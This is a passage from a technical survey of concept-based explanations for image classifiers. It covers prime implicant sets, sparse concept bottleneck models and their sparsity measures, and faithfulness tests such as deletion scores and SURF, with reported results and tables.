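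To find a prime implicant, OPTIMUS-Prime starts with the full list and, like ReCAP, removes concepts one at a time as long as all the margins stay positive. The result again depends on the order of removal. Removing legs first leaves stripes and mane, while removing mane first leaves stripes and legs.

With only two classes, removing the concepts that add least to the margin first gives the smallest possible set. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) proved in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that finding one prime implicant of a linear classifier takes log-linear time, about as long as sorting the features. With more classes, a concept may matter a lot against one rival class and hardly at all against another, so no single order is best. Finding the smallest set is then an integer programming problem, which is impractical to solve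 with many concepts. Hoarau and colleagues use two shortcuts. LowGain removes the concept that adds least to all the margins combined. MaxMin removes the concept whose removal keeps the smallest margin as large as possible, and recalculates after each removal.

### Why the guaranteed sets are so large

Hoarau and colleagues tried these rules on their classifier of cats, dogs and birds, which has 512 final features.

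| Removal rule | Average size of the set | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaxMin | 353.8 | 331 ms |
| LowGain | 372.0 | 6.2 ms |
| No ordering | 434.4 | 5.0 ms |

Even the best rule kept 69% of the features. Neither shortcut is certain to find the smallest set, so smaller sets may exist, but there are good reasons to expect large ones.

The guarantee has to hold for every combination of values between 0 and 1, including combinations that no photograph would produce. Each feature is an average over 196 places in the image, so it comes close to 0 or 1 only if nearly all of those places do. In the worst case for "cat", every free feature is at whichever extreme counts most against "cat".

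Redundant neurons make this worse. Neurons that respond to the same pattern rise and fall together in real images, but the calculation lets each one vary independently. Suppose ten identical neurons split the score for a zebra's stripes equally, contributing 0.4 points each. The smallest guaranteed set then has eight entries (six stripe neurons, legs and mane) instead of two, even though the classifier's scores are unchanged.

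The figure of 354 is therefore a count of neurons, and we can infer little from it about how many recognisable things the classifier needs to detect. Grouping duplicates into one concept before the search would probably shorten the list considerably.

More classes would probably enlarge the smallest set that guarantees a prediction, because each rival class adds a condition the set must meet. In artificial data with 64 features, MaxMin's sets grew from an average of 46 features with four classes to 54 with twelve.

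The method also requires everything after the concepts to be linear, which is true at the last layer of most classifiers but not at earlier layers. The activations must have an upper limit too, but in most modern networks they have none. Hoarau and colleagues added a sigmoid function to their network to keep each activation between 0 and 1. For an unmodified network, they suggest estimating the range from a sample of images, but the guarantee would then be only statistical.

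### Ruling out impossible values

Prototype networks offer a partial test of how much impossible values inflate these sets. In many of them, a match depends on the distance $d$ between an image patch $z$ and a prototype $p_i$. Once the distance to another prototype $p_j$ is known, geometry limits the rest:

$$|d(z,p_j) - d(p_j,p_i)| \;\le\; d(z,p_i) \;\le\; d(z,p_j) + d(p_j,p_i)$$

For example, a patch very close to the royal beak can't also be close to a prototype far from the royal beak.

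Soria and colleagues compared this distance constraint with a simpler rule, which assumes only that no unlisted prototype matches more strongly than the weakest one on the list. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the guaranteed sets averaged 8.7 entries with the distance constraint and 41.4 with the simpler rule. Some of that difference may come from the search, because only the distance version later removes unnecessary entries.

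The sets were still often large. For a network that identifies 200 bird species, the simpler rule needed an average of 239 prototypes, while the usual explanation shows about ten. These averages don't quite establish Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all of the usual explanations are misleading. For cars, the average was 12.3 prototypes when the network was right and 140.6 when it was wrong, so ten may well have been enough for many of the correctly classified cars. Misclassified images also needed larger sets in the other collections, and the researchers suggest that a large set could be a sign of an unreliable prediction.

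Set size also depends on the design of the network. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) tested PIP-Net, whose final layer has mostly zero weights and no negative ones. Its smallest sets averaged 103 prototypes for flowers, 30 for pets and 18 for birds, compared with 199, 99 and 314 for ProtoPNet, the original prototype network. Some of the gap arises because the two networks have different numbers of prototypes. But a prototype with zero weight for both the predicted class and a rival can't affect the margin between them, so a sparse final layer also leaves fewer values to fix.

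### Minimal sets of named concepts

A weaker requirement also gives smaller sets. *DD-CAM* (2026) looks for channels that together preserve the prediction, and guarantees that no single one can be dropped without changing it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses named concepts, and lets each concept outside the set either stay as it is in the image or be erased. Stripes alone are then sufficient in the zebra photograph, because the legs and mane can be erased but not strengthened.

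They define an abductive explanation as a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased, and a contrastive explanation as a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. For the zebra, stripes alone satisfy both definitions.

Their concepts are 150 to 300 common words, depending on the network. CLIP's text encoder turns each word into a concept vector, and a linear map carries the classifier's activations into CLIP's space and back. Erasing a word from the activations is harder than setting a number to zero, because the vectors for different words overlap. Canizales and colleagues compare three methods:

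- Ortho, their own method, makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the erased concepts' scores to zero and leaves the other scores as they were. (A score here is the dot product of the activations with a concept vector.)
- SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the erased ones. The rewriting alone often changed the predictions of a VGG19, so the researchers did not use it for that network.
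- LEACE learns from example images how to change the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept. It was so slow that it found no abductive explanations within the limits of the search.

Ortho has a formula. If $z$ holds the activations, the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors and $t$ holds the desired scores, the new activations are

$$r = z - C\,(C^{\top}C)^{+}(C^{\top}z - t)$$

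where $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when there is one. Take two concept vectors, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and activations of (2, 2), which give scores of 2 and 2.8. Erasing the first concept changes the activations to (0, 3.5). The second activation has to rise from 2 to 3.5 to keep the other score at 2.8. With hundreds of overlapping words, erasure could easily produce activations unlike those of any real image, and the network's response to them may not reveal much about its normal behaviour.

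The guarantee is also weaker in practice than the definition implies. Checking one set properly would require a test for every combination of the remaining concepts, or about $2^{290}$ tests if 290 remain. Canizales and colleagues instead erase all the remaining concepts at once and run a single test. This is enough if restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original prediction. They checked that assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one after another. The prediction stayed the same in 72% of the tests for correctly classified cars, and in 53% to 99% across the groups of images they tested. An abductive explanation found this way is therefore often sufficient, but not guaranteed to be. Canizales and colleagues prove that contrastive explanations do not depend on the assumption.

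### From one image to a behaviour

Canizales and colleagues found far more explanations per image than the zebra's two minimal sets. For cars that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, a quick search with Ortho found an average of 42.5 abductive explanations per image. Trying every set of one or two concepts found 216, and testing each car's explanations on the other cars raised the quick search's average from 42.5 to 548. For satellite photographs of lakes that a VGG19 mistook for pasture, the average reached 10,234. These numbers depend heavily on how the program searches, but they make a single correct list for each image unlikely.

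Canizales and colleagues therefore look for explanations that many images share. They define a behaviour as a group of images that the network treats alike, such as cars it classifies correctly or trucks it misclassifies, and count how many images in the group each explanation applies to. When counting, they distinguish concepts with positive scores from those with negative ones. For the cars, the two most widely shared abductive explanations with Ortho were a positive score for "taxi" and a negative score for "flight".

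For each of the four behaviours the researchers present in detail, five or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image under at least one of the erasure methods. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones did. This supports short lists less strongly than it seems to, because two images share an explanation only if their sets of concepts match exactly, which is more likely for one concept than for five. The researchers also left out images whose label did not change when the whole vocabulary was erased, which are the images the vocabulary explains worst.

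Some of the shared explanations are hard to believe. When CLIP itself classified satellite photographs of annual crops, the five most widely shared explanations included "fairy" alone and "coal" alone. The vectors for these words may overlap with whatever CLIP uses to recognise fields, without CLIP detecting anything like a fairy, so the concepts in a minimal set can still be wrongly named.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) replaces the worst case with a trained opponent. For each photograph, one network picks 32 concepts and another predicts the class from those alone. During training, the opponent picks 32 misleading concepts, and the classifier learns to resist them or to abstain. On ImageNet, the classifier was right for 67.0% of images when given the helpful concepts, compared with 76.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The opponent led it to a wrong label in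 fewer than 0.1% of cases. A stronger opponent might mislead it more often, and the theoretical guarantee depends on two quantities that researchers generally can't estimate from data. Turan and colleagues chose the limit of 32 before training.

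## The case for training classifiers to use few concepts

Turan and colleagues could stop at 32 concepts because they had trained the classifier to use only 32. Some researchers think anyone who wants a short explanation should also train the classifier to use few concepts. They argue that shortening the list afterwards misrepresents a classifier that relies on many concepts, because the small contributions left out can together change the label. If the classifier could use only a few concepts, the explanation could include all of them.

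### From features to concepts to classes

A concept bottleneck model scores a list of named concepts and then computes the class from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and others introduced the name in 2020 for classifiers trained on images that people had labelled concept by concept. In many newer versions, a language model proposes the concepts and another program labels the images. Most keep a trained network up to its last layer and replace only what follows. A new concept layer turns the network's final features into scores $q_1(x), \dots, q_K(x)$, and a final layer adds these up for each class:

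$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{k,c}\, q_k(x)$$

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, train the two new layers as follows:

1. Ask a language model for the visual features of each class.
2. Use Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts written descriptions, to look for those features in the training images of the class. Drop any feature it never finds.
3. Train the concept layer to predict which features the detector found.
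4. Freeze the concept layer and fit the final layer to the correct labels, with a penalty on its weights.

The last step minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathrm{CE}(s(x), y) + \lambda\Big(\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images, $W$ holds all the weights, and CE (cross-entropy) is small when the correct label $y$ gets a high probability. The term $\lVert W \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, produces the zeros. It falls by the same amount for each unit a weight shrinks, however small the weight already is, so a weight that improves the predictions too little shrinks to exactly zero.

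To measure the result, Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class, where $C$ is the number of classes:

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} \mathbf{1}[w_{k,c} \neq 0]$$

In the table for the invented zebra photograph, five concepts have a weight for "zebra" and four for "horse", so the NEC is 4.5. To reach a chosen NEC, the program starts with a $\lambda$ so large that nearly all weights are zero, lowers it in steps and keeps the solution closest to the target. It then sets the smallest weights to zero until the average is exact. Srivastava and colleagues recommend an NEC of 5 so that users can easily inspect every concept behind a decision. They did not derive the figure from how many concepts the classes need. It is also an average. Most classes in their models used about five concepts, but a few used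 more.

### Keeping only the five largest weights

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether a shortened list of concepts misrepresents a model. In four concept bottleneck models that identify 200 bird species, they kept only the five weights with the largest absolute values for each species and counted how many predictions changed. LF-CBM, LaBo and LM4CV are earlier models that also take their concepts from language models.

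| Model | Limit on NEC | Predictions changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VLG-CBM | 5 | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | None | 49.21% |
| LaBo | None | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | None | 98.34% |

VLG-CBM was almost certain to pass this test because most species had only about five weights to begin with. The evidence for the argument comes from the other models in the table, where the five strongest concepts per class account for no more than half of the decisions.

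However, the test is harsher than the usual way of shortening an explanation. It keeps the same five concepts for every photograph of a species, whereas an explanation of a single photograph normally lists the concepts that contribute most to that photograph's score. A concept with a modest weight but a very high score would appear on that list, but the test would drop it. The figures therefore show that a short description of a class can be badly wrong, but they probably overstate the problem for single images.

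Training with the limit reduced accuracy only slightly. VLG-CBM identified 75.79% of the birds at an NEC of 5, compared with 76.70% for the ordinary network it was built on.

### Meaningless concepts that classify well

Limiting the number of concepts is also meant to reduce information leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about the class that is unrelated to the concept's name. Leakage is possible because the scores are continuous. With enough concepts, the final layer can reconstruct the network's original features from the scores, whatever the names mean.

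Srivastava and colleagues prove this for concepts that are random mixtures of the features. Let $w$ be the weights of any linear classifier that uses the $d$ original features, and let $E(k)$ be the average squared error of the best imitation built from $k$ random concepts. Then

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w \rVert^2 \;\text{ for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \;\text{ for } k \ge d$$

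where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. Each random concept reveals one more direction of the feature space, and $d$ of them reveal all of it. A ResNet-18 has 512 final features, so 512 meaningless concepts can reproduce any linear classifier on them exactly.

The theorem assumes that every class can use every concept. A low NEC rules this out, so random concepts should then do much worse than meaningful ones. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5 and average accuracy over six NEC limits from 5 to 30.

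| Concepts | Birds, NEC 5 | Birds, average | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLG-CBM | 75.79% | 75.82% | 73.15% | 73.98% |
| LF-CBM | 53.51% | 69.11% | 60.30% | 67.92% |
| Random | 68.91% | 73.44% | 41.49% | 61.97% |

Limiting each class to five concepts works roughly as intended on ImageNet but not on the bird dataset, where random concepts still reached 68.91% accuracy, well ahead of LF-CBM's named concepts. The underlying network had already learned to separate the bird species, and the final layer could use the five most useful of 512 random concepts for each. High accuracy with five concepts per class is therefore weak evidence that the concepts match their names.

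### Counting the concepts behind one decision

An NEC limit can also be too strict. ImageNet's pineapples may be peeled or still growing in a field, an example from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. The class may need a long list of concepts even if each photograph needs only a few. The paper therefore proposes the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts how many concepts it takes to cover a share $\tau$ of the total contribution to a class score:

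$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_x\sum_c \min\Big\{n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_{(i),c}(x) \ge \tau \sum_k u_{k,c}(x)\Big\}$$

Here $u_{k,c}(x) = |q_k(x)\,w_{k,c}|$ is the size of a concept's contribution, and $u_{(i),c}$ is the $i$-th largest. When $\tau$ is 0.95, the counted contributions must add up to at least 6.27, which is 95% of the zebra score of 6.6. Stripes, legs and mane add up to 6.0, so grass must be counted too, for a total of four concepts. The horse score needs three, so the average for this photograph is 3.5. When $\tau$ is 1, NCC and NEC are the same as long as no concept score is exactly zero.

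The model in the same paper, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the network it replaces. A sparse autoencoder finds them in that network's final features. GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, names each concept after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that don't, then labels up to about 1,000 images per concept. Those labels are used to train the concept layer.

| Images | Original network | M-CBM, NEC 5 | M-CBM, NCC 5 | M-CBM, average for NCC 5 to 30 |
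| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 bird species | 76.67% | 72.54% | 73.70% | 74.18% |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 79.37% | 69.38% | 72.75% | 75.51% |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 71.23% | 72.18% | 73.64% |

Switching from NEC to NCC helped most with the skin lesions. With only seven classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 35 concepts. The model used 29 under NEC and 47 under NCC. Some gain was likely anyway, because an NCC of 5 is a looser limit than an NEC of 5.

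The M-CBM paper also reports a flaw in VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM's detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it, so learning a concept proposed for a single species is nearly the same as learning the species. When the bird concepts were replaced with random phrases such as "bird pizza", VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy with an NCC of only about 1.5. When the detector checked every image for every concept, accuracy with the real concepts fell to 69.12% at an NCC of 5. VLG-CBM's strong results with five concepts are therefore partly due to this shortcut. M-CBM avoids the shortcut, but at an NCC of about 10 or more it does no better with real concepts than with random words.

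### Selecting concepts for each image

A limit per class also does little to shorten the list for the classifier as a whole. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, found that LF-CBM used an average of 4,238 of its 4,521 ImageNet concepts for each image, because a concept with no weight for one class usually has weight for another. Their own model, UCBM, finds concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation and puts a gate between the concept scores and the final layer:

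$$\pi_k(x) = \max(0,\; q_k(x) - o_k)$$

The model learns a threshold $o_k$ for each concept, and a gate blocks any concept whose score is below its threshold, so that it has no effect on any class. A penalty on the gate's output keeps most concepts blocked. Training also switches off a random fifth of the concepts at each step, because the classifier otherwise tended to rely too heavily on a single one.

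| Images | Concepts available | Used per image | Accuracy | Accuracy without the gate | Original network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 21.0 | 79.03% | 79.60% | 80.9% |
| 200 bird species | 200 | 80.8 | 74.58% | 74.64% | 76.7% |
| 365 kinds of scene | 1,825 | 51.4 | 50.86% | 51.90% | 53.69% |

The figures without the gate also leave out the random switching-off. On ImageNet, going from nearly 3,000 concepts per image to 21 lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. The model uses these 21 for all 1,000 classes, so the figure is not comparable with an NEC of 21. Schrodi and colleagues set the penalty strengths separately for each collection, looking for a good balance between accuracy and sparsity. A different balance would have given different counts, so the rows do not show that birds need four times as many concepts as ImageNet's objects.

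### Concepts that several classes share

Classes can share concepts, so adding up the concepts of each class counts some of them more than once. In FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' network, "basketball" and "volleyball" had four concepts in common. M-CBM's ImageNet model at an NEC of 5 has about 5,000 non-zero weights spread over 2,343 concepts, so a typical concept contributes to about two classes. In M-CBM's bird model, a typical concept contributes to about four.

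In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much classes should share concepts. Their program merges concepts whose scores rise and fall together across the images, then assigns the merged concept to every class that had one of the originals. On CIFAR-10, deer and horses shared hooves, cars and trucks shared headlights, and only birds had a beak. The program also limits how many exclusive concepts each class may keep. Accuracy rose sharply when the limit went from zero to one and levelled off after two. Partial sharing beat both a separate list for each class and a single list for all classes.

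Averaged over 11 collections of images, this model reached 78.3% accuracy with 545 concepts. DN-CBM, which uses a sparse autoencoder, reached 77.3% with 8,192, and the most compact rival reached 71.8% with 291. These are totals for all classes, which Zhao and colleagues prefer to NEC because controlling NEC requires changes to the training. They combine the total $m$ with accuracy in one score:

$$\mathrm{CEA} = \frac{\mathrm{accuracy}}{(\log_k m)^{0.25}}$$

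where $k$ is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could tell the classes apart in principle, which is 10 for ImageNet. The penalty is mild. Going from 500 to 5,000 ImageNet concepts lowers the score by only about 8%, and the exponent that makes it so is a free choice.

A single exclusive concept per class may also be less useful than it appears. Zhao and colleagues' program, like VLG-CBM's, marks a concept as present only in images of the classes it belongs to. An exclusive concept labelled this way is nearly a label for the class itself.

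### Irrelevant concepts in a linear model

All these models compute a class score as a weighted sum of concept scores. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* that this makes a model select concepts it doesn't need. In their simulation, a class score stays flat until the score for concept A passes 0.5, then rises steadily. Concept B has no effect on the class, but its score is high when A's is low. With A alone, the weighted sum is a straight line, which can't stay flat and then rise, so it explains about 80% of the variation in the class score. Adding B brings this to 94%, so B enters the explanation only because it cancels the line's slope where the class score is flat.

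Their model, HCBM, gives each concept a curve instead of a weight. It fits many small decision trees to the concept scores and then splits their combined output into one curve per concept. In the simulation, this explained 99% of the variation and left B with almost no role. On real images, they compared it with a linear model that had the same candidate concepts (accuracy here gives every class equal weight):

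| Images | Linear, NEC 3 | HCBM, NEC 3 | Linear, NEC 5 | HCBM, NEC 5 | Linear, NEC 10 | HCBM, NEC 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 27.5% | 55.4% | 41.2% | 60.5% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| 200 bird species | 29.4% | 31.8% | 44.1% | 40.4% | 64.5% | 62.6% |
| 45 kinds of satellite scene | 67.3% | 81.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 87.5% |

The number of concepts a class appears to need depends on how the model is allowed to combine them. On ImageNet, HCBM with five concepts per class nearly matched the linear model with ten. It had no such advantage on the bird dataset, where each species has only about 30 images and curves are harder to fit than weights.

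Equally accurate models can also differ in how relevant their concepts are. On CIFAR-10, both models reached 96% accuracy at an NEC of 10. But the linear model used many irrelevant concepts as evidence for "frog", including "ratline" (part of a ship's rigging), "horse's foot" and "feline". HCBM had only one irrelevant concept for that class. Bénard and colleagues then added decoy concepts, made by mixing the scores of real ones with noise. At an NEC of 5 on ImageNet, decoys made up 72% of the linear model's selections and 3.8% of HCBM's.

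Training for few concepts also shrinks the sets of concepts that guarantee a prediction. In both kinds of model, about half of the selected concepts were enough. For a satellite photograph of a highway, four of the seven concepts in the highway score were enough, including slip roads and lane markings. Hoarau and colleagues' classifier, which had no limit on its concepts, needed 69% of its 512 features.

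### Measuring the number for each class

An NEC of 5 fixes the average number of concepts per class in advance. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets this number vary and searches for a sufficient set of concepts for each class. Its model learns which concepts tend to occur together, which imply others and which exclude one another, so it can fill in missing concepts from the known ones. The search ranks concepts by how strongly the class score depends on them and how poorly other concepts can replace them, then tests short lists drawn from this ranking. In each test, the model keeps its scores for the listed concepts and reconstructs all the others. The list passes if, on a separate set of images, the model predicts both the concepts and the class at least as well as before.

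For five types of white blood cell, the sufficient sets averaged 6.6 of 24 concepts, so some types needed more concepts than others. For birds, the average was 8.4 of 112 concepts, but the search found a sufficient set for only 166 of the 200 species. The other 34 may well need the most concepts, in which case 8.4 is too low an average for all 200 species.

These sets are "sufficient" in a weaker sense than prime implicants, because they preserve average performance but guarantee nothing about any single image. In another respect, the test is stricter than necessary, because the model must also be able to reconstruct the omitted concepts from the listed ones. ReCAP only had to keep one diagnosis unchanged, and it used an average of 2.15 findings per blood-cell image. The 24 concepts are also yes-or-no versions of 11 attributes, such as nucleus shape, so one positive answer can determine several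 others. Sui and colleagues tested the sets by giving the model the true values of the listed concepts. With the bird sets, the model separated each species from all the others with 97.4% balanced accuracy, but it would probably do worse if it had to detect those concepts itself.

### Explaining a different model

The main objection to this approach is that it explains a new classifier rather than the original. VLG-CBM, M-CBM and UCBM keep the original network's features, but they train the final layer to predict the correct labels, not to reproduce the original's mistakes. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that the two classifiers agree. Of the 14 concept bottleneck models that Bénard and colleagues list, only two are aligned with the original network, and one is partly aligned.

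A concept-based model can instead be trained to imitate an existing model. Bénard and colleagues fitted HCBM to the scores of an object detector that labels vehicles, aircraft and boats in aerial images. At an NEC of 5, HCBM agreed with the detector's labels 90% of the time and explained 65% to 76% of the variation in the scores, depending on the class. A linear model agreed 67% of the time. At an NEC of 10, HCBM's agreement rose to 93%, but at least a fifth of the variation in the scores remained unexplained, even though the task had only three classes.

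The value of training a classifier to use few concepts depends on which classifier people will use. Someone auditing a classifier already in service learns little from a replacement that may not share its faults. If the replacement goes into service, its own explanation is the relevant one, but it is usually a few percentage points less accurate than the original.

Even then, a short list of concepts explains only the classifier's last step. In VLG-CBM, each concept score is a weighted sum of all the network's final features, and nobody has explained those features. A score named "cardboard flaps" could rise whenever a carton photograph has a watermark. The explanation would then list cardboard flaps, and the auditor would miss the watermark again.

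## Whether faithfulness scores can settle the number

An explanation that attributes a prediction to cardboard flaps can look convincing even when the network is responding to a watermark, so researchers also test explanations against the network itself. When a paper reports that some number of concepts is enough for a class, the evidence usually comes from one of two tests. In a deletion test, researchers remove concepts in order of importance and measure how much the network's accuracy or logit falls. In a surrogate test, they compute a prediction from the explanation and compare it with the network's. Researchers can repeat both tests with more and more concepts, but the point where the score stops improving is not necessarily the number the class needs.

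### Deleting concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues used ACE to extend deletion tests to concepts. They looked for the smallest set of concepts that is enough for the right label and the smallest set whose removal makes the label wrong. They also pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, making 100 collages for each of 100 classes. For 20 classes, including "zebra", the network labelled more than 80% of the collages correctly. For somewhat under half of the classes, it got no more than about 40% right. The test can't show whether four concepts were too few for those classes or the collages were too strange for the network to handle because of their blank backgrounds.

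Later methods remove concepts in other ways. MCD fills the gap left in the image from its surroundings, HU-MCD masks it, and CRAFT sets the amount of the concept to zero and rebuilds the activations. Deletion tests are still used, and *ConEx* (2026) ranks its method against ACE, ICE and MCD partly by deletion and insertion scores.

Faithfulness scores are a poor guide to how many concepts a class needs, because they also depend on how large the concepts are. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that accuracy falls most sharply when one concept covers the whole object, but a reader would learn no more from that concept than from a heatmap. In their own test, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept when they found the concepts with PCA. This did not show that one concept was enough, because PCA had failed to separate a dog's head from its fur.

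The number of classes also affects the score. The deletion score in the FACE paper is the area above the accuracy curve, and FACE's own concepts scored 0.891 on ImageNet but 0.635 on four face attributes. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the network needs fewer features to tell four attributes apart. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, because the network gives every image the same label once all concepts are removed, and that label is right for one class in four on the faces and one in a thousand on ImageNet.

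Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore argue that deletion tests should compare importance measures only on the same concepts at the same layer, since a different number of concepts would distort the comparison. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues kept the concepts fixed and showed that the class score fell faster when concepts were deleted in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score. That is reasonable evidence about the ranking, but it doesn't settle how many concepts to use.

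### When zero does not mean absent

Kumar and Ahuja raise two more basic objections. The first is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. In the invented factorisation of a zebra photograph, the shaded flank had activations of (2, 1, 0) for edges, texture and green, all from stripes. Setting stripes to zero leaves (0, 0, 0). But a zebra without stripes would still have a coat, and the texture channel would probably respond to it. The deletion removes the coat along with the stripes, so the test attributes the effect of both to stripes.

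Averaging over the values a concept could plausibly take, given the rest of the image, would be more accurate than using zero, but it would require a good model of which values go together and a lot of computation.

The second objection is that the altered activations may be unlike anything the network produces for a real image. A network can behave erratically on such inputs, so a fall in accuracy may reflect the strangeness of the input more than the importance of the concept. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few concepts in the early layers of their networks that were "always on". The network has hardly ever worked without them, so we can learn little about any particular class from its response to their removal. The researchers repeated the test without deleting those concepts.

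Unrealistic inputs also make it possible to cheat the test. Kumar and Ahuja cite work on heatmap-style explanations in which researchers changed a model's behavior on such inputs so that its explanations no longer revealed the undesirable features it used on real inputs.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several partial repairs from research on heatmaps. ROAR retrains the model on images with the important parts removed, so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. However, retraining shows whether a network could learn the class from what remains, not whether the original network relied on what was removed. The shape of a gap can also reveal the class, so ROAD fills the gaps with plausible pixels and skips the retraining.

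### A surrogate simple enough for a reader

Surrogate tests do not change the image or its activations. ICE's test rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the network's own final layer. The ConceptSHAP test, from the work on completeness scores, does the same but learns the function that rebuilds the activations. Kumar and Ahuja object that neither calculation uses the concept importances, although readers see them in the explanation. Both tests also originally used only the label or the score of the correct class.

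Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), starts from the idea that a surrogate stands for the reasoning a reader would do to get from the explanation to the prediction. It should therefore be as simple as possible and use everything the reader sees. SURF multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance and adds up the results:

$$\hat s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_{c,k}\, q_{c,k}(x)$$

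Here $q_{c,k}(x)$ is the amount of class $c$'s concept $k$ in image $x$, $\beta_{c,k}$ is its importance, and $b_c$ is the network's own bias. Nothing is learned. SURF then measures two errors over $N$ images and $C$ classes:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_x\sum_c |s_c(x)-\hat s_c(x)|, \qquad \mathrm{EMD} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_x\sum_c |p_c(x)-\hat p_c(x)|$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) compares logits, while the earth mover's distance (EMD) compares the softmax probabilities $p_c$ and $\hat p_c$. The EMD ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that the explanation puts on the wrong classes.

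The two errors can disagree. In the invented zebra photograph, a list of stripes, legs and mane makes both logits 0.6 too low, which gives a logit error of 0.6 but a probability error of zero. Stripes alone give a logit error of 3.7 and a probability error of 0.13. Kumar and Ahuja report both errors because logits have no fixed scale and give the predicted class no special weight, while probabilities can look right when the scores of the unlikely classes are badly wrong.

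### Random explanations as a check

No one has a list of explanations known to be faithful, so Kumar and Ahuja made some. They took a ResNet-50 trained to sort photographs into 101 classes and gave each class a single concept, its own weight vector, with the vector's length as the importance. This explanation is the final layer itself, so any sound test should give it a perfect score. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and after that the concept vectors as well. The scores should get worse at each step.

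The table gives the share of labels that each surrogate matched, with the probability error in brackets.

| Explanation | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test | SURF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network's own weights | 100% (0.000) | 9.0% (0.865) | 100% (0.000) |
| Random importances | 100% (0.000) | 9.0% (0.865) | 97.5% (0.862) |
| Random importances and concepts | 3.3% (0.882) | 97.6% (0.125) | 1.3% (0.883) |

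ICE's test gave random importances a perfect score because its calculation doesn't use the importances. The ConceptSHAP test scored the completely random explanation far above the perfect one. That test's learned function has about a million parameters, so a good score can come from the function instead of the concepts.

The 9.0% probably also reflects a failure of training. With one concept per class, the learned function could in principle have reproduced the network exactly by multiplying each concept's amount by the right vector. In a second version of the test, Kumar and Ahuja trained the function to match the logits directly, and it got about 6% of the labels right in all three cases. A better-trained function might have given the perfect explanation a higher score, but the test would still ignore the importances.

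SURF passes the check. Its middle row shows that with random importances, 97.5% of the labels still matched, even though nearly all of the probability was in the wrong place. A claim that some number of concepts "preserves the prediction" is therefore weak if it is based only on matching labels.

### Seven methods with five concepts each

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. One of the methods, CDISCO, finds concept vectors by singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA.

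| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Labels matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

CRAFT matched nine labels in ten, but its logit and probability errors were about the same as those of the completely random explanation, which were 3.17 and 0.883. Even the sparse autoencoder, the best of the seven, put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes.

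The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on two other networks, although its probability error rose to 0.567 on a VGG11, where it matched only 62.4% of the labels. ICE matched 93.7% of them, despite a higher probability error. In a third task, explaining a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimates by an average of 3.67 years. The network's estimates differed from people's actual ages by about five years.

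Deletion tests can rank the same methods differently. On ImageNet, CRAFT scored well above ICE on Bhusal and colleagues' deletion score (0.752 against 0.484, where higher is better), but ICE did much better than CRAFT on SURF's probability error. The two comparisons also used different networks and numbers of concepts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### How much of the error comes from the test

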